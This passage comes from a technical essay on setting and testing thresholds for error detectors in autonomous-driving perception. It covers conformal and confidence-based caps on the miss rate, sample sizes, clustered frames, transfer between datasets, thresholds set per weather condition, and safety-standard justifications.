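The conformal rule's guarantee holds, but this particular threshold still has a more than one in four chance of exceeding the cap. That may be acceptable in research, where the average over many datasets matters. A manufacturer that installs one threshold in a million cars has more reason to use the high-confidence rule.

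This rule needs more data. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the most cautious threshold can't meet the tolerance, no other can, so the rule requires a minimum number of held-out cases. For that threshold, which is the lowest error score, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^*n*.

| Cap on the FNR | Error frames needed, conformal | Error frames needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
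| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Error frames used to set the threshold can't be used for training, which is a problem when errors are scarce. The algorithm of Tong and colleagues uses half of the error frames for training and half to set the threshold. If too few are used for the threshold, a low FNR can be guaranteed only with a high FPR. Luo and colleagues prove that a rule based only on the order of the scores, with *n* error frames for setting the threshold, can't guarantee an FNR of at most ε with an FPR below 1 − (*n* + 1)ε. With 19 error frames and an FNR cap of 1%, the FPR is at least 80%.

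### What a cap costs in false alarms

Luo and colleagues tested their method on a driver-alert system that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles and warns the driver if one is about to come too close. They drew one trajectory from each scene of nuScenes and of a larger dataset from Lyft, and each calibration set had only about 50 to 70 unsafe cases. Over 100 random splits, the average FNR stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. With ε at 5%, that limit is between 6.4% and 7.0%, depending on the number of unsafe cases. The FPR on nuScenes was generally well below 1%.

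Those results are excellent, but the task is easier than catching perception errors because the alert system has a direct prediction of the distance that defines danger, whereas an error detector has to infer mistakes from indirect signs. A closer analogy is the same paper's second experiment, in which a network estimated the chance that a robot would pick up an object and the system had to warn of failures. The FPR was 11% at an FNR of 5%, and 4% at an FNR of 10%.

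The researchers then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The FNR stayed within its limit, but the FPR rose to between 90% and 95%. Given enough error frames, any detector can meet any FNR limit, because the procedure lowers the threshold until it does. A guaranteed FNR is therefore not evidence that a detector is good.

Lowering the cap on the miss rate can cause many more false alarms. Sandireddy tested two public models that detect fire and smoke in photographs, with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995. At a threshold of 0.5, they missed 17.3% and 8.4% of the images with fire or smoke. After calibration with a cap of 5%, the first model missed 4.8% and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the other images. With a cap of 1%, it missed 0.9%, but its false alarm rate quadrupled to 9.2%. Some of the hardest images had a score of 0, so no useful threshold could catch them.

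Detectors A and B, the hypothetical pair with equal AUROCs, do much worse. When their FNRs are capped at 5%, their FPRs are 83% and 57%. If drivers will accept an FPR of at most 5%, the developer needs a better detector.

Conformal methods can cap either the false alarm rate or the false negative rate, so readers also need to check which one a "guarantee" covers. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, calibrates its threshold on successful runs. This caps the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm but does not limit missed failures.

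### When frames come from the same drive

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out error frames and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. This is a weaker assumption than independence. Two error frames from the same drive may closely resemble each other, but each on its own can still be exchangeable with calibration frames from other drives.

Even if the assumption holds, misses can cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to individual drivers, most of whom will face one dangerous situation at most, but concede that it matters more to a company with a large fleet. An average FNR of 5% could mean that misses are scattered across ordinary days, or that the detector catches nearly every error on most days and almost none in fog, when thousands of cars would lose their warning at once.

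Their evidence against such clustering is weak. They report that the variance of the FNR across random splits of the Lyft data was very low, for example 0.0019 with ε at 4%. That is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than ε. Chance alone would produce a similar spread with about 50 unsafe cases, so the result doesn't suggest clustering. But the experiment used only one trajectory from each scene, so it couldn't have detected clustering within a drive.

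One remedy is to calibrate on drives instead of frames. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for a related kind of monitor. It takes only the hardest positive frame from each recorded run and calibrates on the values of those frames. For an error detector, that would be the lowest-scoring error frame of each drive, and *n* would be the number of drives. This also gives a stronger guarantee: in a new drive with errors, the detector would catch every error frame with a probability of at least 1 − ε. However, the threshold would usually have to be lower, and a developer might not need every error frame caught if each error raises one early alarm.

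In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that alerts a test pilot to abort a manoeuvre. They counted a failure as missed unless the alert came at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft became unsafe. They calibrated the monitor on 50 unsafe simulated flights, using the scores recorded 0.25 seconds before each failure. They then ran it on 500 test flights, repeating this for ten calibration sets, and the average miss rate stayed below the cap.

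For a car, the same definition would exclude an alarm on the last frame before impact. A driver would need far more than a quarter of a second to take over, and errors are harder to recognise further in advance. The simulated flights also satisfy exchangeability because the researchers drew the aircraft's properties from one fixed distribution, but driving data may not, since roads and weather vary.

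### How many error frames a test needs

After setting the threshold, the developer has to check the FNR on error frames that weren't used to set it, and driving datasets often contain few error frames. For example, the rates Yatbaz and colleagues published for the object detector FCOS on KITTI imply that the test set had 98 error frames, in which case each missed frame would add about one percentage point to the FNR.

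The version with the highest AUROC missed 48 of the 98 errors, or 49%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 59%, even if the frames are independent. The version that missed only one error has an observed FNR of 1.0%, but its true FNR could be as high as 5.6%.

A paper that compares two detectors on the same frames has to report how often they disagree, because their FNRs alone don't show whether the difference could be due to chance. Another version of the detector missed 40 of the 98 errors, eight fewer than the first. If it caught everything the first one caught and eight more, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. If it instead caught 28 errors that the first one missed and missed 20 that the first one caught, the two FNRs would be the same, but chance alone would produce a gap of at least eight about 30% of the time.

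A low FNR is especially hard to establish. If a detector misses none of 98 independent error frames, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its FNR is below 3.0%. Showing that the FNR is below 1% takes 299 error frames with no misses, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. With one miss, it takes 473 error frames. At KITTI's apparent base rate of 6.5%, annotators would have to label about 4,600 frames to find 299 error frames.

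Independence is the weak point of all these numbers, because neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the formula

effective number of frames = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of frames in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same cluster. Suppose a test has 300 error frames from ten episodes, each with a pedestrian whom the object detector overlooks for three seconds at ten frames a second. With a correlation of 0.8, the 300 frames are worth about 12 independent ones. Without a single miss, they show only that the FNR is below about 22%.

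Evaluators should therefore count episodes or drives as well as frames, and assign each drive to only one of the training, calibration and test sets. Even collections of still photographs can contain hidden clusters of similar images. Sandireddy noticed that two of the missed fire images were near-duplicates.

### Testing on a different dataset

Error frames from Karlsruhe cannot establish the FNR in Boston, however many there are. Yatbaz and colleagues measured how well an error detector trained on one of two datasets works on the other. The table gives their results with FCOS, using the paper's own labels for the datasets.

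| Evidence | Trained on BDD100K, tested on KITTI: AUROC | FNR | Trained on KITTI, tested on BDD100K: AUROC | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 0.614 | 23.9% | 0.575 | 2.0% |
| Several layers | 0.500 | 0% | 0.413 | 0% |
| Raw activations | 0.361 | 99.9% | 0.378 | 0% |
| Pruned activations | 0.474 | 0% | 0.500 | 0% |

In five of the eight tests, the detector missed no errors, but its AUROC was 0.5 or lower. Given the limits that an operating point places on AUROC, these detectors must have raised false alarms on at least 50% to 62% of error-free frames, depending on the detector. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that such detectors put most frames into the error class. Someone who read only the FNR column would think the detectors had improved when moved to a new country. By contrast, the detector with an FNR of 99.9% raised almost no alarms on errors.

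Summary statistics could still rank frames to some extent, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66 across FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but their operating point wasn't stable. With Faster R-CNN, the FNR was 86% in one direction and 13% in the other. Using YOLOv8, a newer object detector, didn't solve the problem. Pruned activations had an AUROC of 0.92 when trained and tested on KITTI, but only 0.54 on KITTI after training on BDD100K.

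The paper may have swapped some of its labels for training and test data. With Faster R-CNN, the same-dataset results on KITTI imply 107 error frames. Several rates listed as tests on BDD100K fit KITTI's error counts exactly. For example, 2.04% is 2 out of 98, 13.08% is 14 out of 107 and 94.39% is 101 out of 107. Among the rates listed as tests on KITTI, an FNR of 99.91% is impossible with 98 errors, since 97 misses give 98.98% and 98 give 100%. The rows for pruned activations seem to fit the printed labels. This is all inferred from the published rates, so it's unclear which direction of transfer is harder, but the detectors rank frames poorly in both.

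A new threshold would help little here. The developer could hold out error frames from the new dataset and meet any cap on missed errors, and Luo and colleagues reasonably say that a few dozen examples are easy to collect. But if a detector ranks frames no better than chance, its FPR would be as high as that of the random numbers in their experiment. Such a detector would have to learn from the new data before any threshold could be useful.

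### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

Conditions also change within one drive. A cap that holds over all frames may fail in the conditions where warnings matter most, because a low miss rate on easy errors offsets a high one on hard errors. In the fire study, the two models met the overall cap of 5% but missed 8.2% and 8.6% of the images that showed only smoke.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated a separate threshold for each condition. They capped the share of objects that YOLOv8 overlooks at 20% and counted the false boxes it then reported. Limiting the errors that an error detector misses is the same statistical problem.

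On DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in bad weather, the model missed 25.1% of objects in fog when one threshold was used for all conditions. The miss rate in fog exceeded the cap in 98% of 200 random splits. With a separate threshold for each condition, the model missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in fog, rain, snow and sand, and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. On BDD100K, the model missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when the threshold was set on clear days. Thresholds set for night brought this back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false boxes per image, too many for any planning system to use.

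The method also depends on identifying the weather while the car is driving, and the researchers' camera-based estimators couldn't reliably identify fog. If the system picks the wrong condition, it uses the wrong threshold, probably when that does the most harm. A cautious system could use the lowest threshold among the conditions it can't rule out, but this would cause more false alarms.

Each additional condition also needs its own error frames. Taylor and colleagues divide BDD100K into seven combinations of weather and time of day. Showing an FNR below 1% in each would take 7 × 299, or 2,093, independent error frames with none missed. Rare conditions such as fog at night will provide the fewest error frames, so a developer may have to accept a higher FNR limit in them or keep the automated system switched off.

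### Where a cap could come from

A cap of 5% or 1% on the FNR is a convention unless someone derives it from a safety requirement. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, has a measure that resembles the share of errors caught. This measure, diagnostic coverage, is the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control, and 99% counts as high. Because it applies to hardware failures, the 99% figure doesn't establish that an error detector for perception needs an FNR of 1%.

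Diagnostic coverage, as defined in ISO 26262, concerns hardware faults such as a broken sensor or a corrupted memory cell. Engineers can list these faults and estimate their rates. An object detector can miss a pedestrian while all the hardware works as designed, so diagnostic coverage is not a sound analogy for a perception monitor's FNR. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a hardware fault, and it leaves developers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. None of the three documents appears to prescribe a maximum FNR for a perception monitor.

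This fits a wider trend. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, describe a move from conformance with detailed requirements towards high-level objectives that developers can choose how to meet. The developer then makes a claim, supports it with evidence and answers the reasons for doubting it. For example, someone could doubt a claim that the FNR is below 1% because most of the test frames came from a few drives. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask for a justification that the requirement captures the property of interest. An FNR calculated with an unsuitable rule for what counts as an error would not capture it.

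A developer could derive the cap on the FNR from a tolerable crash rate. Suppose the aim is at most one crash per 100,000 hours from missed perception errors, and one missed error in 10,000 leads to a crash. The error detector can then miss at most one error every ten hours. If the object detector makes ten errors an hour, counting each episode once, the FNR can be at most 1%. If it makes one error an hour, the FNR can be as high as 10%.

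These inputs are invented, and the chance that an error leads to a crash is as hard to estimate here as it was when setting the cost of a miss. The calculation also assumes that every alarm prevents the crash. If drivers respond to only 90% of justified alarms, one error an hour goes without a response even when the detector misses nothing. That rate is ten times the limit, and no threshold can bring it down to the limit.
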